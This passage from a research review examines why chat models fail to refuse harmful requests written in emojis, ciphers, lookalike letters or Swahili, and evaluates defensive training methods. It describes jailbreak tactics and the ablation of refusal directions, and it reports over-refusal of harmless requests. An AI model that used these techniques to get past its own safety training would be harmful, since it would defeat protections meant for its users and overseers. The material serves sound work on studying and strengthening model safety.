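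The 35 listed tactics don't include emojis, Base64 or ciphers. But WildJailbreak does cover at least one closely related tactic, which replaces harmful keywords with pseudonyms or coded language, much as an emoji can replace a word. "Coded language" was also among the most common themes in the larger pool. Some of the mined groups may involve emojis or ciphers too, so their absence from the list doesn't show that WildJailbreak lacks them.

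Older safety datasets seem narrower. The researchers sampled 500 requests from each of three datasets, including HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, and found between 1.8 and 2.1 tactics per request, compared with 6.3 in adversarial messages from real users. The gap is partly due to selection, since they kept only user messages that had drawn a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. The result still supports Wei and colleagues' view that safety data have little variety, at least for these datasets.

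*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a study of formatting, provides the closest figure to an emoji count. It covers 700,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a mixture of datasets, including HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and many general conversations. Emojis appeared in 0.50% of the preferred answers and 0.61% of the rejected ones. However, the theory concerns emojis in requests, and a model can refuse a request full of emojis without using any itself. If 0.5% of requests also contained emojis, they would appear in about 400 of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests and about 27 of the 5,457 safety examples used in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024).

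Even a few hundred training examples might affect a model's behaviour. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model on about 71,600 pairs without special formatting, and it preferred answers with lists 51.0% of the time. Adding roughly 100 pairs (0.14% more) in which the better answer contained a list raised this to 71.5%. The experiment shows that a tiny share of the data can have a large effect, although a preference for lists is much easier to learn than recognising harm expressed in emojis.

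*Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that an automatic classifier marked as safe 97.4% of the samples in Tulu, an open collection for training chat models, and 99.1% of those in SmolTalk, a similar collection. These labels concern the content of a conversation and don't show whether anyone wrote in emojis or code.

Researchers have better documented which languages safety training data covers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes PolyGuardMix, a dataset of 1.9 million rows in 17 languages for training guard models, which are separate models that screen requests or answers for harm. But Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) report in *How I Aligned Your Model* that English dominates the datasets that teach chat models to refuse. They tested several open models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and on translations of those requests. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no unsafe answers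 to the English requests but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translations.

That rise is consistent with a lack of non-English safety data, but translation was not the only change. Neuwinger and colleagues also turned each request into a template, paraphrased it and filled in new harmful terms, so some of the increase may come from rewording. Results also varied by model. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell from 13.0% to 5.3%, while the rate for Qwen3.5 27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both conditions. The test can't show whether Qwen's developers included other languages in its safety training or refusal carried over from English.

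### A count that would test the premise

None of these figures shows how many harmful requests with emojis, Base64 or ciphers a chat model learned to refuse. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a similar count for a guard model, which learns to classify text. Of the 464,092 rows in its training set, 38,729 (8.3%) contain obfuscated text, and the paper breaks these down by type. This count doesn't measure refusal training, but developers could count obfuscated requests in refusal training data the same way.

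Olmo would be a good place to start because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data along with the models. A program can find emojis by their code points and Base64 by trying to decode strings that look like it. Ciphers are harder to detect automatically, so people would have to check a sample. They would also need to separate emojis that replace words from decorative ones, for instance by deleting the emojis and seeing whether the sentence is still complete.

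The count should include harmless requests too, since these could teach a model to answer anything that contains emojis. For each kind of emoji use or encoding, it would fill in four numbers:

| | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
|---|---|---|
| With the form | a | b |
| Without it | c | d |

If the training data contained few refused requests in an unusual encoding, such as emojis, that would confirm that the model had few examples to learn from. Comparing refusal rates would show whether refusals were also rarer among requests in that encoding than among other requests. Suppose the data contained 50 refused and 9,950 answered requests with emojis, but 10,000 refused and 90,000 answered requests without them. Refusals would make up 0.5% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the model could learn to treat an emoji as a sign that it should answer.

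Researchers would then have to test the same model on emoji requests and on plain paraphrases of them. If the model had been trained on almost no refusals of emoji requests but refused both versions equally often, its refusals would have carried over to emojis without many examples. If it had been trained on thousands of these refusals and still answered the emoji versions more often, missing data would be a poor explanation. If it had been trained on few and gave many unsafe answers to emoji requests, the result would fit the missing-data theory, but only retraining the model with more of these refusals could show that the shortage was the cause.

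## What happens inside the model

To refuse a harmful request written in emojis, a chat model has to decode the emojis, detect that the request is harmful and begin its answer with a refusal. If it answers the request instead, it may have failed to detect the harm, detected it too weakly or too late, or detected it and answered anyway. The output doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers try to tell them apart by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at each layer.

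### How emojis affect the first word of a refusal

When Cui and colleagues asked models directly about harmful intent, GPT-4o recognised it in most emoji requests and Llama 3 8B in fewer than half. They also measured how emojis change the probability that a model refuses when it receives only the request.

They took 100 harmful requests that the models refused in plain form, replaced the sensitive words with related emojis and kept the rest of each sentence, so, unlike in their main test, only the replaced words differ. The measure, called PACT (Prompt Attribution and Contribution Tracking), compares the natural logarithms of two probabilities:

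PACT = ln(p_emoji) − ln(p_plain)

Here p is the probability of the first token of a refusal, such as "I" or "Sorry". If emojis lower p from 0.9 to 0.45, PACT is −0.69. PACT was consistently negative for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the models no longer refused some of the requests.

A drop from 0.02 to 0.01 also gives −0.69, though it would rarely change the answer. Emojis may also lead a model to phrase its refusal differently or to ask what an emoji means, which lowers p without making a harmful answer more likely. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the exact probability of a refusal token outside that group is unknown. Because the emojis replaced the most obviously harmful words, ordinary euphemisms might have lowered the probability just as much. Most importantly, PACT measures the end of the process, and a failure at any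 earlier step would make it negative.

Cui and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the model's last-layer activations at the final token of each request. The plain and emoji versions formed separate groups. The researchers suggest that this shift may move emoji requests past the boundary that safety training taught the model.

The split between the emoji and plain-text versions on the plot is weak evidence of a loss of safety. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. The plotting method, t-SNE, reduces these to two while trying to keep close neighbours together, so the distance between two groups on the plot means little. The versions also contain different tokens and often lead the model to start its reply with different words. Either difference could separate them without any loss of safety. A useful control would be to plot "How do I bake a cake?" and "How do I bake a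 🍰?" in the same way. If harmless pairs also split into two groups, the original plot shows only that the model represents emojis differently from words.

### Where meaning outweighs form

Work on languages gives another reason to doubt a plot of the last layer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, gave models the same questions in several languages and examined whether the activations at each layer grouped by question or by language. They used the silhouette score, which works on the full activations instead of a two-dimensional picture:

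s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

For one activation, a is its average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means the activation is closer to another group than to its own.

Suppose a model receives a question about cakes and a question about bicycles, each in English and Swahili. At one layer, the activations for translations of the same question lie 2 units apart, and those for different questions lie 5 units apart, whether or not the languages match. Grouping the activations by question gives each one a silhouette score of (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.6. If they are grouped by language instead, each activation is 5 units from the other member of its group and an average of 3.5 units from the members of the other group, so its score is (3.5 − 5) ÷ 5 = −0.3. The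 higher score for grouping by question shows that the activations at this layer cluster more by meaning than by language.

Yang and colleagues define the semantic bottleneck as the layer where the average score by question most exceeds the average score by language. In seven models with 28 to 64 layers, this layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was layer 14 of 32. Language dominated in the early layers and again near the end, as the model prepared its output. If emojis behave like another language, we would expect plain and emoji requests to separate in the last layer even if the model treated them as equivalent in the middle.

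In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests in English and Swahili formed one group and harmless requests in both languages formed another. Yet on one test set the model answered 46% of the Swahili requests unsafely, and 13% of the English ones. The model therefore seems to represent harm in Swahili requests without reliably acting on it. But the evidence for these groups is another t-SNE plot, and it doesn't show whether the Swahili requests that the model answered were in the harmful group.

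Recognition also depends on how proficient a model is in the language. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the bottleneck activations for English, Chinese and Korean requests, then tested it on Swahili ones. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier's accuracy rose with the model's score on Swahili exam questions and levelled off for the strongest models.

Yang and colleagues compared emojis that were close in meaning to the words they replaced with emojis that were harder to interpret. Before any extra safety training, attacks succeeded 29% of the time with the closer emojis and 33% of the time with the harder ones. The researchers argue that the harder emojis require several steps of inference, in which case their harmful meaning may not yet be present at the bottleneck. However, they didn't measure how emoji requests group there.

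### Directions for harm and refusal

Showing that a model groups harmful requests together doesn't show how it turns that into a refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern of activation that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and averaged the activations at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. The difference between the averages is a candidate refusal direction:

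r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each layer and token position in a model gives a different candidate for the refusal direction, and the paper used the one that changed refusal most effectively on separate requests. Removing the part of every activation that lay along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

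These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but they don't show what it represents. The harmful requests were also the ones the models refused, so the difference between the averages could reflect harm, refusal or both. A side result suggests that the two are separate. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests without its standard instructions, which tell it to avoid harmful content, and to 22.6% with them. The model could hardly have followed those instructions without still recognising harm.

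*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer still resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the marker that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so the same request resembled the harmless requests that the model answered.

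Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first of these positions. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction to harmless requests caused refusals, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish them. They therefore had the model judge whether a request could cause harm, answering "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The examples in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides came out as follows:

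| Request to judge | Unchanged model | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Added: Certainly | No |
| A harmful request | Certainly | Subtracted: No | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model answer "Certainly" when asked whether baking a cake could cause harm. A direction that merely produced refusals would not have had this effect, so this is good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgement of harm. The evidence that the refusal direction leaves that judgement unchanged is weaker. Adding it made the model answer "No" for both the cake, where that was correct, and the harmful request, where it was wrong. Because "No" is also a typical word of refusal, the direction seems to push the model towards such words whatever the question, so these answers reveal little about its judgement.

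Later work found that refusal itself involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including crimes, hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them had almost the same effect, but the main comparison added them at strengths that made the models refuse nearly everything, which would hide most differences.

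In Llama 3 8B, removing the refusal direction derived from general safety requests turned 14.1% of refusals across all 11 sets into non-refusals, compared with 69.5% for a direction derived from a mixture of the sets. Different refusals therefore seem to share a common component while also having components of their own. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly found that the direction for wrongly refusing harmless requests diverges from the one for refusing harmful requests and varies between layers.

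A model can refuse encoded text because it seems harmful, suspicious or unreadable. GPT-5.3 Instant often refused coded requests, replying in ordinary English. Such refusals might not use the activation direction that researchers find by comparing plain harmful and harmless requests, so a weak signal along that direction would not prove that the model was about to answer.

### Tracing harm through an invented code

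Mohan Li and colleagues examined activations in Llama 3 8B after teaching it their letter code. They prepared each harmful request and its harmless counterpart in both plain English and the letter code. They trained linear probes on a separate set of plain-English pairs. These probes are simple classifiers that predict whether a request is harmful from the activations at one layer. They then applied the probes to the coded requests without retraining.

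The results below use AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Requests | Layers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16–20 | About 99% |
| Coded | 0–7 | About 50% |
| Coded | 16–20 | About 80% |

Mohan Li and colleagues conclude that harm in coded requests emerges later and less distinctly than in plain ones. Their figures for layers 16 to 20 support "less distinctly", but "later" has less support because they give no plain-text figure for layers 0 to 7. Poor performance in the early layers is also unsurprising, since the coded words consist of different tokens and the model is still deciphering them there. When the researchers switched off the changes that training had made to layers 0 to 7, the model's success at recovering the plain text fell from 85.3% to 2.3%.

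The AUC of 80% could mean that the model represents harm more weakly in coded text, or that it represents harm just as strongly but along a different direction, which a probe trained on plain text would partly miss. Training a probe on coded requests would help to distinguish these explanations. If that probe reached 99%, the model would be representing harm clearly, but perhaps in a form that its refusal mechanism doesn't respond to.

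Probes can also pick up signals unrelated to meaning. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied plain-text probes to 15 encodings, and 14 passed a standard significance test. Only two passed a stricter threshold based on the probes' scores for encodings that the model could not read. In their data, request length alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of about 65%. They withdrew one of their own explanations that relied on probes.

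Mohan Li and colleagues pair harmful requests with harmless ones of about the same length, which should remove most of the length problem. But they report no threshold based on text the model can't read. They could get one by running the same probes on Llama 3 8B before it learned the code.

The researchers tested whether the weaker signal causes unsafe answers by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They saved activations from selected parts of the early and middle layers while the model processed a plain harmful request, then substituted them while it answered the coded version. Unsafe answers fell from 52% to 2% in the model that had learned the code from harmless examples, and from 68% to 8% in the model whose training examples were 10% harmful.

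These effects are very large, and they are stronger causal evidence than the probes provide. But the copied activations contain everything the model had computed in those places about the plain request, including its ordinary English wording, so the result doesn't isolate the harm signal. Mohan Li and colleagues report no control patches. The most useful control would copy activations from the plain harmless twin. If those also prevented unsafe answers, the patch might work by disrupting the answer or changing its subject. They could also patch coded harmless requests with activations from their plain versions to check that the model still answers them.

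The outcome measure raises a similar doubt because a confused reply lowers the rate of unsafe answers as much as a refusal does. A narrower experiment would add only the harmfulness direction to coded requests and count refusals. If this produced as many refusals as the full patch, weak recognition of harm would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Where the process fails for different inputs

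In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B for three kinds of prompt that had drawn harmful answers. Persona prompts produced a clear harm signal but little refusal signal, so the model seems to have recognised the harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2, where a classifier based on the model's harm signal flagged 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got past the model's refusals.

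Requests disguised as program code, the closest of the three to an encoding, produced neither signal and looked much like harmless prompts. This suggests that the model missed the harm while reading. Both signals appeared at a moderate level once it began to answer. Chua and colleagues argue that recognition during the answer comes too late, because the model has already committed to answering. This would also help explain why Llama 3 8B refused more coded requests when it first restated them in plain English, since it then had a chance to recognise the harm before answering.

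Prompts from PAIR, which another model had reworded repeatedly, showed the reverse of the persona pattern, with a refusal signal but no harm signal. The model still answered them, so a refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Chua and colleagues derived the harm signal by comparing AdvBench requests with ordinary conversations. The two differ in style and subject as well as harm, so a prompt could lack the signal partly because it doesn't read like AdvBench.

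The likeliest failure therefore depends on the input:

| Input | Likeliest failure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona or persuasion in plain language | Harm recognised but not acted on | Neither is an encoding |
| Request disguised as program code | Harm missed in the prompt, partly recognised during the answer | The harm direction may reflect style |
| Invented letter code | Harm recognised weakly or late | No control patches |
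| Swahili | Harm recognised but not acted on, at least in stronger models | Grouping seen mainly in a plot |

A model can also refuse encoded text without recognising harm in it. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests written in ordinary English and 10% of harmless ones on similar topics. When they replaced some letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and added a sentence announcing the encoding, the model refused 99% of each, although it could read most of the text. Placing only the announcement before unaltered harmless requests raised refusals to 83%. Qwen2.5-7B still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when they were encoded, refusing 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones.

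The evidence on emojis points to different failures in different models. GPT-4o missed the harm in 13% of emoji requests when asked directly, but it gave top-severity answers to 65.8% of the rewritten requests in Cui and colleagues' main test. If it missed harm at the same rate in both tests, missed harm could explain top-severity answers to at most 13% of the requests. It would then have given such answers to more than half of all requests despite being able to recognise the harm. This is only a rough bound, because the two tests used different emoji versions. Llama 3 8B missed the harm in 59% of requests and gave top-severity answers to 28.5%, so missed harm could account for all of its failures.

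GPT-4o's ability to recognise harm when asked doesn't show how strongly it registers harm when it is just given the request. Emojis make harmful intent less explicit, and explicitness seems to affect both recognition and refusal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a study by Karne in which guard models and monitors of internal activations flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times more often than answered ones. If emoji requests follow the same pattern, the ones a model answers would tend to be those with the weakest harm signal. Researchers could check this in an open model by measuring activation along the harmfulness direction for plain and emoji versions of the same requests. A strong signal in the emoji requests that the model answered would mean that it recognised the harm but didn't act on it, while a weak signal would suggest that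 it didn't recognise the harm.

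## Trials of changes to safety training

If a chat model can read a harmful request in emojis but doesn't refuse it, its developers could add refusals of emoji requests to the training data or try to make refusal depend on what a request means. Researchers have tested versions of both ideas. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment), which uses a small classifier inside the model to signal to the model that a request is harmful. In July 2026, Chua and colleagues published HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which trains a model's harm and refusal signals to appear together. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train a model to refuse in several independent ways. The tests of these three methods differ too much for their main results to be ranked.

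| Training | Tested on emojis | Other unusual forms tested | Check for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in an invented letter code | No | The same code | Exam questions only |
| Refusals of past-tense requests | No | The same tense | Yes |
| LASA, and ordinary training in the same three languages | Yes | Seven other languages | General ability only |
| HARC | No | Requests disguised as program code | Yes, in plain English |
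| Fail-closed alignment | No | Reordered words, Base64, ROT13, missing vowels | Yes, in plain English |

### Adding examples of the missing form

Adding refusals in an unusual form to safety training can close most of the gap for that form, as Mohan Li and colleagues found with their letter code in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's refusals of past-tense requests worked even better but increased over-refusal. Both teams tested the form they had added, so their results don't show whether refusals in one unusual form carry over to others, which matters because developers can't list every form in advance.

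An experiment on code-breaking shows that neural networks can sometimes generalise in this way. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a small network to decipher quotations in which every letter stood for another letter, using some of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ possible ciphers of this kind. They kept the amount of training fixed and varied only the number of different ciphers in it, from 10 to 10,000. With 1,000 ciphers, the network learned its training examples but was unreliable on new ciphers. With 1,500, it deciphered new ones almost perfectly.

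Refusal may not follow the same pattern. Shen and Smith's ciphers all belong to one family, and a single method solves them, but no common rule links emojis, Base64 and Zulu. Each enciphered text also has its own correct answer, so a network has to work out the letters to do well on new ciphers. Refusals are much the same whatever the request, so a model could get every harmful training example right by learning to refuse anything that looks strange. This is a reason to add harmless requests in the same forms along with the refusals, since they would penalise that shortcut.

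General safety training can also improve how a model handles an encoding that the training doesn't target. Zhang and colleagues tested copies of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, that its developers released after three successive training stages. They used harmful requests and harmless ones on similar topics, written either in ordinary letters or in lookalike letters with a sentence announcing the encoding. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

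| After this stage | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Lookalikes, harmful | Lookalikes, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 100 | 45 | 99 | 79 |
| Preference training | 96 | 17 | 90 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 96 | 16 | 94 | 48 |

The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shows how well the model tells them apart. From the first stage to the last, this difference rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points in lookalike letters. The two improvements were almost equal, so the training evidently helped the model distinguish harmful from harmless requests in lookalike letters too. Zhang and colleagues stress, however, that the difference stayed about 35 points smaller in lookalike letters than in plain text. A strict version of mismatched generalisation would not predict the improvement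 in lookalike letters unless the training data included them.

All of the improvement came from answering more harmless requests. Refusals of harmful lookalike requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance, so a developer who tested only harmful requests would have seen no benefit.

### Training in three languages, testing in ten

Yang and colleagues' tests of ordinary safety training are better evidence about input forms missing from the training data, because they controlled which languages they added. They took harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, had GPT-4o write refusals, and translated the material into Chinese and Korean. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the English, Chinese and Korean versions, along with general conversations, and tested the models in these three languages and seven others.

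They compared LASA with six standard training methods. The table includes two of these: supervised training on refusals and KTO, a preference method that labels single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. The figures are attack success rates in per cent on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests.

| Model | Added training | English | Thai | Bengali | Swahili | Average of ten |
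|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 4 | 3 | 27 | 56 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 0 | 0 | 13 | 51 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KTO | 0 | 1 | 11 | 57 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LASA | 0 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 13 | 17 | 39 | 46 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 1 | 2 | 16 | 38 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KTO | 1 | 1 | 9 | 19 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LASA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 1.7 |

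Supervised training eliminated Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers in English, but the rate in Swahili only went from 56% to 51%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 100 requests per language, so that difference could easily be chance. The training clearly failed to extend refusal to Swahili, which the model can at least partly read.

But Swahili is the extreme case. Supervised training reduced Llama's rate from 17% to 2% in Thai and from 11% to zero in Italian, although the added data contained neither language. It also halved Qwen's rate in Bengali. Even in Swahili, KTO reduced Llama's rate from 46% to 19%, though it did not reduce Qwen's. Refusal can therefore spread to languages outside the new data, but how far it spreads depends on the model and the language. The models' original safety training may have included some of these languages, which would have made this spread easier.

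The Swahili figures are also the least certain. When people checked 200 of GPT-4o's safety labels, 20 in each language, 96.5% were right overall but only 80% in Swahili. That error rate is too small to explain a fall from 51% to 13%, but it makes smaller differences in Swahili hard to interpret.

### How LASA works

Yang and colleagues first find the semantic bottleneck, the layer where the model groups requests most by meaning. They then freeze the model and train a small network to predict from the activations at that layer whether a request is harmful. If p is the predicted probability of harm, the penalty is

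−ln p for a harmful request, and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one

When the classifier gives a request a 90% probability of harm, the penalty is about 0.1 if the request is harmful but about 2.3 if it is a harmless request for a cake recipe.

The last step trains the chat model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier detects harm, the system places a short English note before the answer, stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. When the classifier recognises a Swahili request as harmful, the English note means that the model no longer has to connect Swahili with refusal by itself.

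Yang and colleagues used a KTO-style method for this step, so the fairest comparison is with KTO alone. LASA reduced Qwen's Swahili rate from 57% to 13% and Llama's from 19% to 8%. On translated HarmBench requests, Qwen's Swahili rate fell from 73% to 25%, but Llama's Bengali rate was slightly higher with LASA (17%) than with KTO (15%).

Further tests suggest that the classifier accounts for most of the benefit. Replacing KTO with other training methods changed LASA's average rate by little more than a percentage point. Moving the classifier to Llama's last layer raised the rate from 2.8% to 8.0%, which is worse than the 4.4% for KTO without a classifier. Perhaps the model learned to rely on the classifier's warning and became more likely to answer when a poorly placed classifier failed to give one. If so, an encoding that the classifier misses could leave a LASA model less safe than one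 with ordinary training.

LASA slightly raised both models' average scores on tests of general ability. But a classifier that wrongly flags harmless questions, such as one about poisonous mushrooms, would hardly affect those scores, because the exam questions and ordinary conversations in the tests seldom resemble harmful requests.

For the same design to work on ciphers, a classifier trained on plain text must be able to recognise harm in enciphered text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that this is possible. It applied a harm probe for Llama 3.1 to five ciphers that rewrite individual characters. After fine-tuning had taught the model the ciphers, the probe's AUC rose to 98.85%, even though the probe had not been retrained. Such transfer is not guaranteed, since Mohan Li and colleagues' plain-text probes reached only about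 80% on their letter code. The fine-tuning with the five ciphers was also designed to make the model unsafe, which may make harm easier to detect than harmless fine-tuning does.

### What happened with emojis

Yang and colleagues also tested LASA and four of the standard methods on emoji requests based on the work of Cui and colleagues. They separated requests whose emojis closely matched the original words from those whose emojis matched more loosely. The figures are again attack success rates in per cent. ORPO and MPO are two more preference methods.

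| Emojis | No added training | Supervised | KTO | ORPO | MPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in meaning | 29 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Loose in meaning | 33 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 21 | 11 |

ORPO, which uses no classifier, matched LASA on the closer emojis and did better on the looser ones. More importantly, every method considerably reduced the rate of unsafe answers, although the training recipe added no emoji requests. Supervised training had barely affected Qwen's answers in Swahili, but it cut the rate of unsafe answers to the closer emojis from 29% to 4%. Much of the original model's weakness to emojis may therefore have come from weak refusal in general, which more plain-text training could improve, rather than from a lack of refusals that contain emojis.

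Emojis may be easier to cover than Swahili because they usually appear in sentences that are otherwise in English. Refusal training has covered most of the words in "How do I bake a 🍰?", where an emoji replaces only the last word, while a Swahili translation would change every word.

These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the tests did not include a version of the requests with words in place of the emojis. Cui and colleagues found that rewording accounted for about half of the emoji effect, so the added training may have improved refusal of reworded requests more than refusal of emojis. Second, the trained models may have refused more requests of every kind. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, which used different data, supervised training raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmless requests from 10.9% to 23.9%. Testing the models on harmless emoji requests would show whether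 the same happened here.

The appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper gives one example of each kind of emoji request. In the first, closely matching emojis replaced a few words of an English sentence, and the LASA model refused. In the second, the emojis formed a loose story, which the model interpreted as a scene about warnings and first aid and explained symbol by symbol. The appendix labels this answer "unsafe", but the accompanying discussion calls it safe and attributes it to a misreading. If the judge also counted such answers as unsafe, the 11% rate for looser emojis includes some misreadings as well as harmful answers. LASA could not be expected to fix such misreadings, because its classifier can only detect a meaning that the model has worked out by the bottleneck layer.

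### HARC

HARC deals with models that recognise harm but answer anyway. Its training uses the harmfulness and refusal directions from the previous section. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the model's activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the similarity between its activation at the end of the whole prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the penalty is

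max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens the refusal signal. For a harmless request, any positive value of either signal adds to the penalty.

Chua and colleagues apply the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that a model can still stop if it recognises harm only after it has started writing. They also train the model on written refusals and penalise changes to its answers to harmless requests. The two signals become linked because the same harmful requests strengthen both, although nothing in the formula ties them together directly.

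The next table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harm scores are the judge's average ratings, rescaled from a range of 1 to 5 to a range of 0 to 1. A score of 0.35 therefore means an average rating of 2.4, not that 35% of attacks succeeded. DPO is a preference method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

| Added training | Rewording by another model (PAIR) | Disguise as program code | Average of four attacks | Harmless requests refused |
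|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.350 | 0.430 | 10.9% |
| Supervised | 0.047 | 0.455 | 0.157 | 23.9% |
| DPO | 0.035 | 0.157 | 0.067 | 48.8% |
| HARC | 0.060 | 0.290 | 0.092 | 3.5% |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.000 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 10.0% |

HARC made the model much safer overall and reduced refusals of harmless requests from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. Supervised training used the same harmful requests and refusals, so comparing the two suggests that HARC's extra penalties helped the model refuse more selectively.

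HARC was least effective against requests disguised as program code, the attack most like an encoding. It reduced the harm score only from 0.350 to 0.290, and the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B was similarly small. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens existing signals, and these requests produced almost no harm or refusal signal to strengthen. They propose including such requests when calculating the two directions but did not test this.

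Supervised training with plain-text refusals raised the score for code disguises to 0.455. DPO lowered it to 0.157, but the model refused almost half of the harmless questions, so general caution may explain much of the improvement. HARC followed by DPO gave the best results on Llama. On Qwen, adding DPO to HARC helped against code disguises but raised the average score for the four attacks from 0.133 to 0.260.

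Chua and colleagues did not test emojis or ciphers. HARC could help a model like GPT-4o if, as the earlier evidence suggests, GPT-4o usually recognises the harm in emoji requests but doesn't act on it. HARC would probably help Llama 3 8B less, because that model often failed to recognise the harm even when asked. The harmless questions were also all in plain English. Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' harmless requests in lookalike letters, so a low rate of over-refusal on XSTest is weak evidence that a model will answer harmless requests in an unusual form.

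### Fail-closed alignment

Removing a single refusal direction is often enough to make a chat model answer harmful requests. Coalson and Hong call such a model "fail-open" because it answers when one part fails. They want it to fail closed, which means it would still refuse.

Their method works in rounds. They find a direction that the model needs in order to refuse, remove it from the activations and train the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They then look for the new direction that the model has come to depend on, remove both and train again. In each round, the activation h becomes

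h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover all the directions found so far. If an activation is (3, 4) and the only direction found is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and the model must base its refusal on what remains. After up to ten rounds, Coalson and Hong stop removing directions and the finished model can use all of them. The training data include 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 4,700 harmless requests with ordinary answers.

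In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When the researchers removed only the latest direction in each training round, the model also developed several directions, but removing them all raised the rate to 97%. The full method therefore seems to produce refusal mechanisms that can replace one another. But the later directions were hardly active on harmful requests, so the model may also refuse in a way this analysis doesn't detect.

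Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. The attack most like an encoding reorders the words of a request and asks the model to restore the original order. It also forbids common refusal words, so it combines an unusual form with competing objectives. Its success rate fell from 61% to 3% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 82% to 21.5% in Gemma 2 9B. Two rival methods protected Gemma better than redundancy did, reducing the rate to zero.

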